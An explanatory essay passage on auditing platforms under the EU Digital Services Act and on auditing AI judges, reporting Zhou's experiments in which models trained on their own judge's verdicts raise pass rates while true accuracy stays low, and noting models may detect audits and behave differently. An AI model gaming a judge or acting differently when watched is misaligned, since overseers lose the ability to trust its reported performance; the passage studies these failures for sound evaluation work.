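Criticism from an auditor doesn't necessarily change a platform's behavior either. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and the site still refused to check ages across its whole service (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

The Commission's own investigations have had more consequences. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, and Temu €200 million, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

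On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can contest the preliminary finding.

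The case also shows how an assessment can measure the wrong thing. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that avoid showing too many similar videos in a row when the videos break no rules but could do harm through repetition. As evidence that the remaining risk was only medium, TikTok cited the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. That number doesn't measure whether the safeguard works, because the safeguard applies to videos that TikTok allows. An auditor could test the safeguard directly by having a sock puppet account watch a few sad videos and counting how many more TikTok recommends.

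Independent researchers need access to data to do such audits at scale, and much of that access depends on the platforms. X ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers data and gave it six months to comply, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

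### A hidden answer key for a judge

Auditing a judge can be much simpler if the questions have known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen models on grade-school maths without showing the judge any correct answers. Each model wrote four answers per question and judged them itself. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected. A program checked each model's final answers on 1,319 other problems against a key withheld from both the model and the judge.

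For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 after two rounds, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the model solved nearly every problem.

Zhou also trained a version on correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts. Its accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's pass rate stayed about the same, so the inflated scores came from rewarding the model for the judge's approval. The equivalent control in the YouTube audit was the bot that copied the real user.

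Zhou created favourable conditions for the failure. The model had to answer in a short format with its usual reasoning turned off, which kept its accuracy low. When it could reason, it solved about 84% of a related set of problems. A simple equation shows why this matters. Let $a$ be the agent's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is

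$$(1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

If accuracy is 0.20 and the judge accepts 92% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, the gap is $0.8\times0.92-0.2\times0.03=0.73$. It could never exceed 0.80, because the judge can't accept more wrong answers than there are. Zhou compared this limit, based on accuracy before training, with the gaps after training:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap | Wrong answers accepted after training |
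|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, short answers | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| 8B model, short answers | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 4B model, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | – |

The limit follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any judge. The useful finding is that the gap came close to this limit when the agent was usually wrong. A judge can be poor even when the gap is small. In the third row, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small only because the agent gave few wrong answers.

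Calculating the limit from accuracy before training also assumes that training won't lower accuracy. In Wang's experiments, one agent's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while its judge came to accept everything. The limit calculated beforehand would have been 0.67, but the gap ended near 0.98.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's scores became inflated in only three of five runs, so a clean audit of one training run is weak evidence about the next.

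### Why a panel of judges shares mistakes

Zhou then asked other models to judge the answers of the 4B Qwen agent. These are the shares of wrong answers they accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B (the agent's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma, which must all accept | 44% | 55% |

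The agent had never trained against Llama or Gemma, yet its wrong answers became more convincing to both. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. The 55% figure is from the most favourable of three runs, which averaged 65%.

Zhou's explanation is that judges without an answer key all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of an agent's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only $0.5^3=12.5\%$. But if their mistakes are independent only among equally plausible answers, all three accept $0.9^3=73\%$ of the plausible ones and almost none of the others, or about 36% of all wrong answers. Once training makes all the wrong answers look plausible, all three accept 73%.

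Zhou proves that this problem affects any rule for combining verdicts in which an extra "accept" never makes acceptance less likely, including majority and unanimous votes. The proof assumes that all the judges become more accepting as the same kind of plausibility increases. It doesn't cover a panel with a member that has different information, such as a program that runs the agent's code.

Most of the panel's failure on the maths problems came from the weakness of its individual judges, and shared mistakes account for the rest. After training, three judges who accepted wrong answers at those individual rates, but whose mistakes were unrelated, would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with the 55% measured. On programming problems, where the agent hadn't trained against any judge, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs. That was more than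 twice what unrelated mistakes would produce, but still less than the strictest judge accepted alone. A panel can therefore be a useful filter before an agent is trained against it.

Using the panel as the reward removed much of that benefit. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Rentschler and Roberts' agent had also learned to satisfy most of a panel. Adding judges to an audit helps only as far as they detect different mistakes.

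### Making the judge answer first

Changing the judging procedure helped more than adding judges. Zhou first told the Qwen judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the answer, without specifying how. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and could accept only a match, the rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer on the 128 problems in this test.

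The judge could see the agent's answer in both cases. Zhou argues that this answer anchored the judge, biasing its own solution towards the agent's, and that committing to a solution first prevented this.

A judge that answers each problem independently of the agent can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, a sign that the judge wasn't working independently.

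However, these problems were easy for the judge. It was allowed to reason, while the agent was not, so it could in effect write its own answer key. On harder programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters became less reliable when it had to commit to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. A judge with 8 billion parameters improved, but it still overstated the pass rate of the programs it picked by 23 points. Zhou leaves tasks such as essays, which have no single final answer to match, for future work.

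Having the judge solve each problem before seeing the agent's answer also worked as a reward. Across three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But using this procedure as the reward makes it part of the training loop, so it is no longer an external check, and the agent and judge could still make the same mistake. The hidden answer key remains the independent check, although Zhou, who also trained the models, controlled it.

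### Checks without an answer key

Where no answer key exists, an audit needs another source of truth.

Fresh human labels are the closest substitute. An audit can ask people to grade a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted, without showing them its scores. A hundred labels are enough to reveal a large problem. If graders find 60% of those answers good, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which is enough to show that the judge accepts many bad answers. Narrowing the interval to 2.5 points either way takes about 1,500 labels.

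People can also share a judge's preference for convincing answers. Zhou cites earlier research in which people sometimes preferred well-written answers to correct ones, and training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators. An audit that gives people a minute per answer may therefore miss the errors that matter most.

Expert review reduces this risk when the expert has the time and tools to check. An expert could write down the main points of a good answer before reading the agent's, which adapts Zhou's remedy to tasks without a single right answer. This adaptation is untested, and experts often disagree about open-ended work. If two experts independently graded some of the same answers, the results would show how much of a judge's apparent error is ordinary disagreement between experts.

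Delayed outcomes, such as whether a code change causes failures over the next month or a financial forecast proves right, depend less on how persuasive an answer is than a judge's score does. But developers may have replaced the agent by the time they see these results. Other things also affect the results, so a good forecast can fail through bad luck. Some outcomes also depend on people the agent can influence. For example, flattery may do as much as good advice to make a client return.

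It makes sense to use these sources together because they fail in different ways. As with labels for training, developers could check some answers picked at random and others picked for their high scores. They should analyse the two groups separately, because only the random sample can be used to estimate how often the judge is wrong overall.

### When the audit becomes part of the loop

An audit loses its independence when developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose 20 agents all have a true accuracy of 60%, and an audit grades 200 answers from each. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of the 20 will typically score between 66% and 67%. Even without cheating, a developer who publishes that score will overstate the agent's accuracy by more than six points.

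Fresh questions would correct this error but not a flaw in the grading. If the graders overrate confident answers, selection favours agents that sound confident, and new questions graded the same way will favour them again. Zhou found that selection by a judge can widen the gap between judged and true performance without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge picked the program it rated best of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate of the chosen programs hardly changed.

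The same can happen if developers revise the training recipe after every bad audit until one comes out well, or if a company changes auditors after a critical report. Developers can limit the damage by using one set of checks for everyday decisions and keeping another, with different graders, for a final result that they look at only once.

A language model may also detect an audit and behave differently during it. In 2026 evaluations, o3 became more responsive to its grader during training, which makes this a realistic concern. A model this responsive might detect a change of grader, although the evaluations don't show a model deceiving an auditor.

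An audit is harder for an agent to recognise if it uses the agent's ordinary work. Zhou's answer key could score that work afterwards, and experts can review answers the agent wrote for real users, so the agent sees nothing unusual while it writes. Specially written test cases are easier to recognise. Sock puppets have the same weakness, since a platform that detected automated viewing could show those accounts a tamer feed than it shows to people.
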